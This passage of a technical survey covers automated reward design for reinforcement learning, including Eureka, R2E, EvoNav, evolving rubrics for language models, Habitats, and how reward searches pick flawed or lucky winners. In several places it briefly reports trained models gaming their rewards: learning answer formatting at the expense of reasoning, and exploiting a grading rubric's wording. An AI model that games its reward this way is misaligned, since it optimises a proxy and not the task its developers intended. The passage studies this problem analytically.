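The robots also drove differently, which the success rates do not show. Robots trained with hand-tuned rewards kept switching between forward and reverse, which made them twirl along the route and back into things they could not see. Those trained with the searched rewards drove smoothly forwards and coped much better with noise.

Chiang and colleagues ran the trained controllers on a Fetch, a real mobile robot, without further tuning. The robot followed an 80-metre route three times without a collision, and in four out of four attempts it passed through a corridor only 30 centimetres wider than itself. It also stopped for, and steered around, a person playing with a dog. The only failures they saw involved obstacles below the laser's view, such as people's feet. These tests show that the behaviour transferred from simulation to a real building. However, there were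 few tests, and none included a robot with a hand-tuned reward, so the evidence that the search improved the controllers comes from simulation.

### Tuning the reward or tuning the learner

A researcher could use 1,000 trials to tune the learner's settings instead of the reward. *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) compared the two approaches on four simulated bodies: a four-legged "ant", a two-legged walker, a humanoid that has to travel and a humanoid that has to stand up. Each body had a standard reward with up to four terms, for progress, effort, impacts and staying alive. One search changed the weights on these terms and left the learner's settings at their defaults. The other kept the standard weights and tuned settings such as the learning rate and discount factor. Both searches had the same number of trials.

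With distance or height as the outer objective and soft actor-critic as the learner, reward tuning did better on all four bodies. The margin was small for the simpler ones, but the travelling humanoid's score was 489% higher. With proximal policy optimisation, reward tuning did better on the walker and the travelling humanoid but not on the other two. Faust and colleagues also found that reward tuning produced more good agents during the search, which matters to someone who can run 100 trials but not 1,000.

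The reward is often the better thing to tune, but the 489% figure shouldn't be given too much weight because it comes from the most favourable of eight combinations. The comparison also leaves out a third option, tuning both together.

The winning weights differed between learning algorithms. For the travelling humanoid, the weight on speed was 2.7 times the weight on impacts with soft actor-critic, but about a quarter of the weight on impacts with proximal policy optimisation. Part of this difference may be luck, since many sets of weights could score almost equally well, but it agrees with Booth and colleagues' finding that the best reward depends on the learning algorithm.

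For the standing-up task, a faithful outer objective would measure whether the humanoid reached its full height of about 1.4 metres, but hardly any agent did. Many got stuck at 0.4, 0.6 or 0.75 metres, probably after learning to sit up or rise to one knee. A yes-or-no objective would have scored all of these as failures and left the search no basis for choosing between them, so Faust and colleagues used the height itself. A yes-or-no objective had worked in robot navigation because some goals were close enough for even a poor agent to reach. An outer objective can be much sparser than a reward, but the search needs some candidates to score better on it than others.

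Even with height as the objective, the best agents only rose to a crouch. The only agent that stood up fully came from a search for the highest standard return, and it kept falling over and getting up.

### A few weights or a whole program

AutoRL and the capture-the-flag agents succeeded with lists of weights, a much more limited form of reward than Niekum's programs. Lists of weights are easier to search because every candidate runs and similar weights usually give similar behaviour, so an optimiser can use earlier results to choose which weights to try next. Trying only five values for each of the robot's six weights would take 15,625 trials, or more than six months at Google's rate of 1,000 trials in 12 days, whereas AutoRL needed only 1,000 trials. Engineers can also read the weights and notice, for example, that the penalty for a collision is almost zero.

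A search can choose unexpected rewards even when it has few options. In *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang, 2021), a search chose a reward of 0 or 1 for each of three ball positions in the video game Pong: behind the opponent's paddle, between the paddles, or behind the agent's own. When the goal was winning, it rewarded the agent only when the ball was behind the opponent. When the goal was long rallies, it rewarded that position as well as a ball in play, although a person would probably have rewarded only a ball in play. When the goal was losing as many points as possible, it set all three rewards to 0. An agent that learns nothing loses anyway, and several other rewards did about as well.

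The drawback is that the search can only set weights for terms the designer has listed. The robot's reward had no term for driving backwards, so the search had to use the other terms to discourage twirling. It also could not make one term depend on another, which a program can do in one line, for instance by rewarding progress towards the goal only when the robot has enough room.

But there are many possible programs. With three kinds of operation and five possible inputs, there are 84,375 different expressions that use three operations and about 366 billion that use seven, before choosing any constants. Most are useless as rewards, and a search by blind variation can rule them out only by training agents with them. This was practical in a grid of 36 squares but not when each trial took 12 hours, which is probably the main reason the larger projects searched over weights instead.

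### What came after

These systems are now mostly of historical interest, though later work built on parts of them. DeepMind built on population-based training with many agents for AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II. Some researchers evolved the learning algorithm instead of the reward, as in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021).

Genetic programming of rewards continues on a small scale. In *Evolutionary Algorithms in Reinforcement Learning*, Gulčíková (2025) evolved extra rewards for CartPole, a standard exercise in which a program balances a pole on a moving cart. In some cases the agents learned up to 15 times faster than with a sparse reward alone, and the evolved rewards still worked when she changed the physics of the cart. But randomly generated rewards also helped, so some of the gain came from more frequent feedback.

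The larger change is that a language model now writes the programs. In *REvolve* (2024), GPT-4 carries out the mutation and crossover. It can combine two reward functions in a way that makes sense for the task, whereas the older method cut them at random points. This makes free-form programs practical even when each trial requires a lot of resources. *R^2E* (October 2026) presents a framework for evolving rewards that organises the search around distinct roles.

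## Reward functions written by language models

Unlike genetic programming, a language model trained on code can write a plausible reward program for a new task on the first or second attempt. In Eureka, a 2023 system by Ma and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4 writes the reward functions. Newer language models and search methods have since produced better results, but many successors keep Eureka's basic loop.

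### How Eureka searches

The search begins with a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's source code that calculates what the robot senses. A script leaves out any existing reward. From the code, GPT-4 can tell which quantities a reward could use, such as the positions of the fingertips. One round then runs as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions in Python, each without seeing the others. Every function has to report the value of each of its terms as well as the total.
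2. For each function that runs, a new policy learns from scratch in simulation by proximal policy optimisation.
3. The program scores each trained policy on the outer objective, such as running speed.
4. The program takes the best function of the round and summarises how its terms and the score changed during training.
5. GPT-4 reads that function and the summary, then writes 16 new versions.

Each search covers 80 candidate functions over five rounds and keeps the best one from any round. Ma and colleagues ran five separate searches per task, for a total of 400 candidates. One search took less than a day on a single machine with eight graphics processors, roughly the same rate as AutoRL.

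The summary in step 4 lists the value of every term at about ten points during training and comes with fixed advice for GPT-4. If success stays near zero, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole function. If a term hardly changes, the learner cannot improve it in its present form, so GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or drop it. If a term is far larger than the others, GPT-4 should rescale it. The summary is a rough substitute for a gradient, since it indicates what to change but not by how much.

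GPT-4 itself learns nothing lasting from the search. Its weights stay fixed, and each prompt contains only the latest best function and its summary.

### One reward and its proxies

In one task, a simulated humanoid has to run as fast as possible, and the outer objective is its forward speed. One second-round function added exp(speed) to exp(torso height). During training, the speed term rose from about 1 to more than 200, while the height term stayed between 3.0 and 3.3. GPT-4 concluded that the height term had little effect, and in the third round it wrote:

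reward = exp(speed / 5) + exp(torso height / 10) − exp(effort / 5)

| Term | What it rewards or penalises | Relation to the outer objective |
|---|---|---|
| exp(speed / 5) | Running forward | Nearly objective-based, with extra weight on high speeds |
| exp(torso height / 10) | Keeping the torso high | Proxy, since a humanoid that has fallen cannot run |
| −exp(effort / 5) | Strong motor commands | Proxy, since the objective ignores effort |

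The score rose from 3.79 to 4.37. The larger divisors may have helped, because at a speed of 5 they cut the speed term from 148 to 2.7, which gives the other terms some influence. But each score came from a single training run, so part of the rise may be luck.

A second example shows that a reward can succeed even when its code does not match its description. A robot hand had to turn an object to a target orientation, and GPT-4 added a penalty that it described as discouraging fast spinning. The penalty is zero up to a spin of 5 and exp(−10 × (spin − 5)) above that, so it is 0.37 at a spin of 5.1 but only 0.00005 at a spin of 6. An object that spins very fast is therefore barely penalised. The score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43. The search keeps whatever scores well, and no step tests whether the code does what GPT-4 described. Batali and Grundy's evolved agents had similar errors in their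 evaluations, and some of those errors were useful.

### Eureka against human experts

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Nine of the tasks were standard exercises, from balancing a pole to running on two legs. The other 20 required a pair of robot hands, for example to pour from a kettle or throw an object from one hand to the other. They compared Eureka's rewards with those from the researchers who had designed the tasks.

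Eureka's rewards matched or beat the experts' on all nine standard tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed ones, or 24 of 29 (83%). The paper's summary also gives 83% as the share of tasks on which Eureka outperforms experts, so that figure seems to include ties. The average improvement was 52%, on a scale where the expert reward scores 1 and a plain task reward scores 0. Ma and colleagues capped each task's score at 3 to keep extreme results from dominating the average.

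The learner's settings had been tuned for the expert rewards, which gave them an advantage in the comparison, but Eureka could test hundreds of candidates against the outer objective while the expert rewards stayed fixed. On average, Eureka's first-round rewards did worse than the experts', and only the later rounds overtook them. The result is therefore good evidence that the search as a whole works, but not that GPT-4 knew more about rewards than the experts did.

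Other tests removed or replaced parts of the system. Writing 32 functions at once gave worse results than writing 16 and then revising the best, so the benefit of revision did not come only from making more attempts. When GPT-4 received the task score but not the values of the separate reward terms, the average score on the standard tasks fell by 28.6%, with larger losses on the harder ones. The older, weaker GPT-3.5 wrote worse rewards than GPT-4, but they still matched or beat the experts' rewards on most standard tasks.

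Ma and colleagues also compared Eureka with L2R, a system in which a language model fills in a template and combines reward terms from a fixed list. L2R did about as well as Eureka on simple tasks but far worse on tasks with robot hands, although its list included parts of the experts' own rewards. AutoRL's fixed list of terms had a similar drawback.

### How far the rewards differed from human ones

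Two reward programs can look different and still reward the same behaviour, so Ma and colleagues measured the correlation between the Eureka reward and the expert reward across the steps of a training run. Most of the correlations were weak, and they tended to be weaker on harder tasks. A few were negative. One Eureka reward for turning an object in the hand had a correlation of −0.26 with the expert reward and scored 45% higher. Ma and colleagues conclude that the search can find design principles that contradict human intuition.

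That conclusion may be too strong, because correlation depends heavily on how a reward scales its terms. In a cabinet-opening task, one Eureka reward had a correlation of −0.30 with the expert reward and scored 12 times as high. It has two terms for bringing the gripper to the handle, each worth at most 1, and a third term, exp(20 × opening). The third term is worth about 7 at an opening of 0.1 and about 2,400 at 0.39, the point that counts as success. A few steps with the cabinet wide open can therefore largely determine the correlation. Despite the negative correlation, the reward has a straightforward design that guides the gripper to the handle and then heavily rewards opening the cabinet.

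Eureka could also start from an expert's reward instead of its own first attempt. On every two-handed task where Ma and colleagues tried this, the resulting reward beat both the expert's and the one ordinary Eureka produced. On the kettle-pouring task, one revision raised the success rate from 11% to 91%. The revised reward used the same distances between hands, handles and spout but rescaled and reweighted them. Ma and colleagues suggest that people know which quantities matter but are worse at combining them. The kettle result fits this explanation, though it may also mean that the original designers stopped tuning early.

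Eureka also helped train a simulated hand to keep spinning a pen between its fingers, which was a new skill at the time. A policy first learned to turn the pen to random orientations, using a reward from the search. It then trained further on the sequence of orientations that makes up a spin. A policy trained only on that sequence never completed a spin.

### A person in place of the score

In another variant, GPT-4 wrote only one reward per round, and a person watched the resulting behaviour and gave feedback in everyday language. The task was again to make a humanoid run.

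The first reward made the humanoid do squat jumps, so the person asked for running. The second included a term for alternating the legs, which the humanoid did while crouching like a duck. The third penalised a low torso, and the humanoid hopped on one foot. In the fourth, GPT-4 added a penalty for unequal use of the legs but left out the one for a low torso, and the person asked GPT-4 to restore it.

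Ma and colleagues then showed 20 students videos of this humanoid and of the one trained with the best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the first, although it ran somewhat slower. Speed had been a proxy too, because the students also cared about how the humanoid ran, and a search scored on speed alone did not select for that.

### Memory, roles and tree search

Eureka's prompts include only the best function of the latest round, so the next round starts from that function even if an earlier one was better. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps a pool of the five best functions so far and gives the language model three roles with different instructions. As Explorer, it reads two functions from the pool and proposes terms that differ from those in both. As Guardian, it makes small changes to the best function, such as rescaling a term that makes training unstable.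 As Evolver, it combines two functions. Each round has 16 candidates, as in Eureka, and the Explorer writes fewer of them as the search continues.

*RF-Agent* (2026) presents a search that arranges reward functions in a tree, with each function's revisions as its branches. The search chooses where to continue using a rule borrowed from game-playing programs, which favours high-scoring branches but adds a bonus for little-explored ones. The weight of this bonus falls steadily to zero. A function with a mediocre score can therefore still be revised into a better one, whereas Eureka revises only the best-scoring function.

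Chang and colleagues compared these methods on six of the standard tasks, using the language model Qwen3-Max to write all the rewards. The table below shows each method's average score, on a scale where the expert reward scores 1. The last column gives the average without the cabinet task, calculated from the paper's results for each task.

| Method | Average, six tasks | Average without the cabinet |
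|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| REvolve | 1.85 | 1.19 |
| RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| R2E | 2.49 | 1.36 |

(REvolve's results for the six tasks actually average 1.97, not the 1.85 that Chang and colleagues print.)

The methods rank in the same order in both columns, but most of the large gain comes from the cabinet task. The expert reward scored only 0.12 out of 1 there, so R2E's perfect score counts as more than eight times the expert level. The better search methods also helped on the other five tasks, but by a much smaller margin. R2E also had the highest average success rate on all eight two-handed tasks in the study.

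Keeping a pool or a tree takes little computing compared with training, so the computing each of the four methods needs depends mainly on how many candidates it tries.

### Cheap tests before expensive ones

Training is especially slow for a robot that has to cross a crowd without hitting anyone. Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *EvoNav*, therefore test rewards in three stages, with eight candidates in each round:

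| Stage | How the search tests a reward | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It ranks recorded trips by the reward and compares the order with a simple rule that puts success first | 10 |
| 2 | It trains a small policy for 8,000 steps | 16 |
| 3 | It trains a full policy for 10 million steps | 3 |

The first stage involves no training and takes minutes per round on an ordinary processor. The whole search needs 24 full training runs, whereas training a full policy for every candidate in all 29 rounds would take 232.

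Zhao and colleagues compared the resulting reward with a hand-written one from an earlier system, CrowdNav++, and with rewards from Eureka and from CARD, a method that screens candidates before training. The policies had the same design, and the simulated people sometimes changed direction on the way:

| Source of the reward | Reached the goal | Collided | Time spent in people's predicted paths |
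|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 89.4% | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Eureka | 86.7% | 10.0% | 7.3% |
| CARD | 91.4% | 6.1% | 7.2% |
| EvoNav | 93.2% | 4.5% | 7.7% |

The automated methods compare less well in the last column. With EvoNav's reward, the robot hit fewer people than with the hand-written reward, but it spent almost twice as much time where people were about to walk. People who share a corridor with the robot might therefore prefer the hand-written reward.

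The evolved rewards are mostly proxies. They penalise closeness to people more steeply at short range, give more weight to heading straight for the goal as the robot approaches it, and discourage detours.

Rewards from the first stage alone led to a success rate of 90.1%, and the second stage raised it to 92.9%. Both stages use little computation. The third stage, which includes all the full trainings, added only 0.3 percentage points. The third stage also reduced collisions from 5.9% to 4.5%, but the share of trips that ran out of time rose from 1.4% to 2.3%. This supports the idea that tests using little computation can find good candidates. Zhao and colleagues also point out that scores have similar distributions at all three stages, but this is weaker evidence because different candidates could rank highest at each stage.

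*InterEvolve* (2026) uses a language model to choose the terms and stages of a reward program for humanoid robots that walk and handle objects, and CMA-ES, the algorithm behind AutoRL, to tune the numbers in it. This division seems sensible because language models can identify which quantities belong in a reward but have no special ability to tell whether a weight should be 0.3 or 0.5.

In most of these systems, a person still has to supply the outer objective. LEARN-Opt, which Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) present in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, receives only a plain-language description of the robot and the goal. Language models then write both the candidate rewards and the measures that rank them. Cardenoso and Caarls report results comparable to Eureka's or better, but the average candidate failed, so they had to run the search several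 times to find good ones. The approach saves work when nobody has a measure of success, but a mistake in the model's measure now affects which reward the search selects.

### Rewards for training language models

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, often on problems with answers that a program can check. The simplest reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. This outcome reward is objective-based and, like other such rewards, often too sparse for long tasks.

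*Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a second language model, the proposer, to search for better rewards. The proposer is a small model with half a billion parameters that learns from the results of its own proposals, whereas GPT-4's weights stay fixed in Eureka.

The proposer cannot write arbitrary code. It writes a formula from numbers, arithmetic signs and four ready-made checks, g₁ to g₄. For tasks with many steps, g₁ is 1 if the model completes the task and 0 otherwise. The others measure the quality of the steps in the first, middle and last third of the attempt. To make this possible, the model labels each action, for example as exploring or planning, and a fixed rule tests whether the action fits its label. One formula from the search was:

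reward = g₁ + g₂ × (g₃ / 2) − g₄ / 3

A successful attempt with step scores of 0.5, 1 and 0 in the three parts receives a reward of 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0 = 1.25. An unsuccessful attempt with the same step scores receives 0.25. Only g₁ measures the outer objective, and the other three checks are proxies.

In each outer step, the proposer writes eight formulas, and a separate copy of the model being trained learns from each. Cheng and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training problems and score each copy by its success on them. The proposer then becomes more likely to write formulas like those that scored above the group's average. The gradient behind this update is

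∇J_out = 𝔼[v(φ) ∇ log π(φ)]

where φ is a formula, v(φ) is the score of the copy that learned from it, and π(φ) is the probability that the proposer writes φ. The slope is with respect to the proposer's weights. Unlike the earlier meta-gradients, this one needs only the final score.

Cheng and colleagues tested two versions. One selects a single formula for the whole of training. The other selects a new formula for each round and continues from the best copy, much as population-based training does. In both cases, a fresh model then trained with the chosen formula or series of formulas. The tests used text-based household and science tasks, with these success rates:

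| Reward | Household, familiar kinds | Household, new kinds | Science, familiar kinds | Science, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 76.6% | 29.7% | 21.1% | 10.9% |
| Average of the four checks | 88.1% | 30.5% | 37.9% | 18.0% |
| Earlier hand-designed reward (RLVMR) | 89.1% | 56.3% | 46.9% | 26.5% |
| One formula from the search | 91.0% | 65.0% | 47.7% | 30.1% |
| A new formula for each round | 91.8% | 76.4% | 98.2% | 31.3% |

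The gains on new kinds of household task are the most impressive, because simply averaging the checks hardly helped there. In the science tasks, changing the formula between rounds doubled success on familiar kinds of task but made almost no difference on new kinds, so much of what the model learned was probably specific to the tasks it had practised.

In mathematics, where the outcome reward already works well, the gains were small. The extra checks concern the form of the answer, such as whether it contains markers like "Step 1". When Cheng and colleagues averaged all the checks, accuracy on a set of harder problems fell from 59.1% to 54.9%, apparently because the model learned formatting at the expense of reasoning. With the formulas found by the search, accuracy rose to between 60% and 61%. When the researchers reversed one check so that it penalised correct formatting, the proposer learned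 to give it a negative weight.

### What the proposer learned

A comparison on school-level mathematics problems tested whether training the proposer improved results. With equal numbers of trials, the final model scored 79.2% with the trained proposer, 77.2% when GPT-4o wrote the formulas after reading earlier scores, and 76.5% with an untrained copy of the proposer. The outcome reward alone gave 75.8%. Training the proposer on past trials therefore helped, but GPT-4o was no longer a strong baseline by then, and a newer model might have done as well.

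In one household search, the proposer seems to have learned mainly to avoid useless formulas. In the first outer step, three of the eight formulas scored zero, either because they had unbalanced brackets or because they penalised success. By the fourth step, every formula worked and the average score had risen from 0.44 to 0.87, but the best score had risen only from 0.895 to 0.898.

The proposer wrote one formula three times in the fourth step, and the copies scored 0.875, 0.893 and 0.879, so differences this small mean little. That formula rewards good steps in the last third of an attempt, while the winning formula, which scored 0.898, penalises them. The scores do not show that good late steps are harmful.

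The search for a single formula took between 40 and 128 training runs, plus the final one. Changing the formula between rounds took less compute, about as much as eight full runs. On the school-level problems, writing four formulas per step instead of eight halved the compute for the search without reducing accuracy.

*Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simpler method that needs even less equipment. The language model Kimi K2 writes 50 reward functions over five rounds, and the search takes about 40 hours on one graphics processor. As in Eureka, the language model's weights do not change. The search ranks the functions by their results on the test set, so that set no longer provides an independent measure of how good the selected function is.

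### Grading rubrics that change during training

Developers often use a rubric for tasks where no program can check whether the answer is good, such as giving medical advice or writing an essay. A rubric is a list of criteria by which another language model grades each answer, and the grade serves as the reward. Each criterion is a proxy, and a fixed list becomes less useful once the model being trained has learned to satisfy it.

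Several groups now let the rubric change during training. *EvoLM* (2026) describes a model that learns to write both answers and the rubrics for grading them. A rubric scores well if it leads the grader to prefer the model's current answers to those of an earlier version. Training with these rubrics gave an average of 69.3% on a suite of standard tests, compared with 66.7% for rubrics written by GPT-4.1. The method needs no human labels, but it assumes that newer answers are better. If the model develops a bad habit during training, the comparison could favour rubrics that reward it.

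In *EvoRubrics* (2026), a rubric writer and the model it grades train against each other. On difficult health questions, the resulting models did much better than models trained with a fixed set of reference rubrics. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) refines the rubric for a single question by testing it on artificial pairs of answers. Three models trained with such rubrics improved. However, GPT-4.1 judged the results and a smaller version of GPT-4.1 graded answers during training, so part of the improvement may come from learning to match how that family of models grades.

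Most of this work on rubrics is closer to reward learning than to reward search, because it selects rubrics by how well they distinguish good answers from bad ones. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a system closer to reward search, OptimSyn, which rewards a rubric writer according to how much the training examples made with its rubrics improve the model. This reward tracks the outer objective more closely but is harder to measure, because a single example has a tiny effect on the whole model. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) includes models exploiting a rubric's wording in its list of unsolved problems.

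### Habitats: rewards without a fixed objective

All these searches look for a reward that serves a chosen purpose. *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, November 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that searches without one. The system evolves a population of reward programs, each paired with a policy trained on it, and does not use a task score to decide which pairs survive.

The survival test compares the policies with one another. The program runs every policy under every reward in the population, and also runs a policy that acts at random. A pair survives if its policy meets two conditions under its own reward: no other policy in the population scores higher, and it beats random action. In symbols, if F(i, j) is the score of policy i under reward j, pair i survives when

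F(i, i) = max over k of F(k, i)  and  F(i, i) > F(random, i)

In an invented example, three policies control a four-legged body:

| Policy | Score under the running reward | Score under the jumping reward | Score under the crawling reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to run | **80** | 10 | 60 |
| Trained to jump | 5 | **40** | 5 |
| Trained to crawl | 50 | 5 | **45** |
| Random action | 2 | 8 | 2 |

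The runner and the jumper survive because each has the highest score under its own reward. The crawler scores 45 under the crawling reward, well above 2, so it has learned something. But the runner scores 60 under the same reward, so the crawling pair disappears.

This test removes several kinds of useless reward. If a reward is constant, no policy can beat random action. If a reward is too hard to learn in the available time, the policy trained on it may do no better than chance. If two rewards are identical, the better policy scores higher under both, so only one reward-policy pair remains unless the policies tie exactly. But the test keeps rewards for pointless behaviour as long as a policy can learn the behaviour and no other policy does it better.

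Habitats therefore has a standard for selection, but whether a reward meets it depends on which other pairs are present. A reward that passes today may fail when a stronger policy is introduced, so there is no single r∗ to find. Robson and Samuelson had to exclude this dependence on other pairs to treat evolution as a search for the best utility function.

A language model produces new rewards in two roles, Planner and Mutator. The Planner reads the table of scores, chooses up to three surviving rewards as parents, and describes a behaviour that the population lacks. The Mutator turns this description into code. In one run, the Planner described a fast, coordinated backward gallop, and the resulting policy learned to run backwards.

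Bolouri and colleagues tested Habitats on three simulated bodies and in a small world where an agent draws, plays and discards cards. They compared it with a version without the Planner and a version that wrote each new reward from scratch. To measure diversity, they scored each policy under all the rewards and averaged the differences between the policies' score profiles. The final populations scored 0.38 with Habitats, 0.22 without the Planner and 0.16 with rewards from scratch. Each method had its own rewards, though, so the profiles do not share a common scale.

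Diversity did not always increase. In the card world, a policy trained to solve arithmetic puzzles outperformed several specialists under their own rewards. The specialists and their rewards disappeared from the population, which became less diverse until the Planner and Mutator had filled it with new kinds of puzzle. A broadly capable policy can thus eliminate rewards that were working well and encouraged behaviours that might still have been useful.

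Bolouri and colleagues therefore also tested whether the evolved skills were useful for other tasks. They chose ten new card tasks before evolution began, and afterwards took 15 surviving policies from each method. Another agent learned to switch between these policies without changing them. After 10,000 practice games, the agent with policies from Habitats won 62% of its comparisons with agents that had trained on the task itself for 20,000 games, compared with 53% for policies from the version without the Planner and 47% for policies from rewards written from scratch. This comparison is fairer than the diversity scores because every method faced the same tasks. However, it covers only the card world, with three runs per method, and the 10,000 games do not include the computation used to evolve the policies.

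## When the search selects the wrong reward

A search keeps the highest-scoring candidate, which may not be a good reward. People who design rewards by hand have the same problem. Booth and colleagues studied both automated and manual design in Hungry-Thirsty, a gridworld where an agent must drink before it can eat.

### What experts did with four numbers

Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, most of them doctoral students, an hour to train the best agent they could. Each participant chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Participants aimed to keep the agent fed on as many steps as possible, and the ten best entries earned an extra $10. The first 12 participants struggled with the original six-by-six grid, so the other 18 used a four-by-four one.

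The researchers then calculated the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether that policy kept the agent as well fed as the best policy for the task. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants (53%) had written a reward that ranked a worse policy above the best one.

One participant reasoned that being hungry and thirsty is worst, that being fed and not thirsty is best, and that avoiding thirst matters more than avoiding hunger. The resulting reward function gave the agent 0.3 for every step on which it was hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy was to stand at the water and drink forever. Most participants (83%) chose values this way, by judging how good each situation is in itself. Only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time.

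Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average. Booth and colleagues used three standard learners to test every reward tried by the 22 participants who had tried several and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. For 15 of the 22 (68%), a rejected reward did clearly better than the submitted one with at least one learner. In their example, the rejected reward kept the agent fed for 138,092 of a million steps, compared with 1,031 for the submitted one.

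The 68% figure probably overstates the problem somewhat. A rejected reward counted as better if it led by 20,000 steps, or 2% of the training. With about three rejected rewards and three learners per participant, there were around nine chances for a rejected reward to reach that threshold by luck.

### Which mistakes a search repeats

A blind search cannot make the most common human mistake because it does not reason about which situations are good. A language model that learned from human code might make it, but training an agent on its reward would usually expose the error. For example, if the agent drinks forever, the reward gets a low score and the search drops it.

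The search only observes what its own learner does with a reward in the time available. It never calculates the best policy for that reward, so a reward with a serious flaw can win if the learner does not find the flaw. For example, AutoRL's winning reward for a mobile robot would have rewarded the robot for parking near its goal.

Automated search tends to fit a reward to one learner as much as a person does, because it scores candidates with a particular learner. It also tries many more candidates than a person does, so luck plays a larger role in which one it selects.

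### A reward that suits one learner

Booth and colleagues trained Q-learners on 5,196 rewards under different settings and ranked the rewards under each setting by how well the agents ate. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.07 between the rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, which means they agreed on only about 53.5% of pairs. It was 0.11 between the rankings for two learning rates.

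They also compared four learning algorithms on 107 rewards that the participants had written. Tau was between −0.08 and 0.13 for five of the six pairs of algorithms, and 0.25 for the sixth, whose algorithms both adjust the policy directly.

These figures depend partly on how mediocre rewards rank against each other, which a search does not need to get right. The tests on winning rewards are therefore more informative. Booth and colleagues compared the best reward for one setting with the top three from another, and the reward chosen for the setting did significantly better in 16 of 18 tests.

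One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents using it stayed fed for about 94,000 of 400,000 steps at a discount factor of 0.8, but for only about 13,000 at 0.99. A likely reason is that a reward of −1 at every step adds up to −5 at a discount factor of 0.8 and −100 at 0.99. Starting estimates near zero are therefore far more optimistic at 0.99, and the agent may keep exploring for too long.

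A reward tuned to one learner can also mislead research on learning algorithms. Researchers often test whether a component of an algorithm is useful by removing it and seeing whether performance drops. If they tuned the reward with the component in place, performance may drop simply because the reward no longer suits the learner.

### A winner that was lucky

Suppose that all 80 candidates in a search, the number in one Eureka search, are equally good and that each is scored once. Their scores then differ only by luck. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest is on average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. If training runs with the same reward have a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner therefore looks, on average, 12 points better than it is.

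The expected overestimate is about 1.0 standard deviation for four candidates, roughly the number that Booth and colleagues' participants tried, and 3.2 for 1,000. Real candidates differ in quality, so part of a winner's lead usually comes from quality rather than luck. If quality and luck vary equally and both follow bell curves, half of the lead comes from quality on average.

In an example from Booth and colleagues' own results, the same reward kept agents fed for an average of 232,055 steps with one algorithm and 107 with another, over ten runs each. When they repeated the comparison with 30 new runs each, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The difference was still significant, but it had shrunk by almost half.

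Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, checked for this effect in a reward search. The agents had to find keys and open doors in small grid worlds, and the candidate rewards paid for four events: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing a door or box. One search used the evolutionary algorithm CMA-ES and the other drew candidates at random. Each tried 120 candidates, with three training runs on each of two tasks. The three best from each search then had ten new runs per task. The score is the average success rate over the whole of training:

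| Finalist | Score in the search | Score in new runs |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, first | 0.707 | 0.587 |
| CMA-ES, second | 0.692 | 0.596 |
| CMA-ES, third | 0.676 | 0.497 |
| Random, first | 0.610 | 0.632 |
| Random, second | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| Random, third | 0.510 | 0.619 |

CMA-ES looked clearly better during the search, but all three of its finalists scored lower in the new runs and ended below every random finalist. Luck during the search explains this drop, but not why the random finalists' scores rose, since selection should have inflated their search scores too. Metoyer suggests that the sets of random seeds, which set each run's starting conditions, may have differed in difficulty. All candidates in a CMA-ES generation shared the same seeds, so an easy set could have raised the whole generation's scores.

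### Rewards that tie until the world changes

Two rewards can score the same in every environment that a search uses and still lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Hungry-Thirsty gives a simple example. Reward A below is the winner of the 2009 search, and reward B is an invented alternative that differs in one value:

| Situation | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 | −0.05 |
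| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Fed and thirsty | 1.0 | −0.05 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the original world, the agent is fed and thirsty only when thirst returns just after a meal, which happens after about one meal in ten. A meal is therefore worth 0.55 on average under A and 0.445 under B. Both rewards favour the same routine of drinking, walking to the food and eating until thirst returns, so the search gives little basis for preferring either.

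Suppose eating no longer requires drinking, and new agents learn in this changed world. The best policy is to stay at the food and eat on every step. This policy also gets the most reward under A, which gives 1 for each meal eaten while thirsty. Under B, a thirsty agent gets −0.05 whether it eats or not, so it still walks to the water before its next meal. If every step succeeds, it eats on about 40% of steps in the easiest layout and 10% in the hardest, as before the change. With reward A, the agent can eat on nearly every step.

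The 2009 search happened to choose the value that works in both worlds, but its environments never tested that value. Human appetites that evolved when food was scarce show the same weakness now that food is plentiful.

In Metoyer's work, the best reward from CMA-ES and the best from random search did not differ significantly on the two tasks used in the search. On a third task that neither search had used, the CMA-ES reward scored 0.457 and the random-search reward scored 0.298. A reward designed by hand, with knowledge of which key and door events mattered in that task, scored 0.768.

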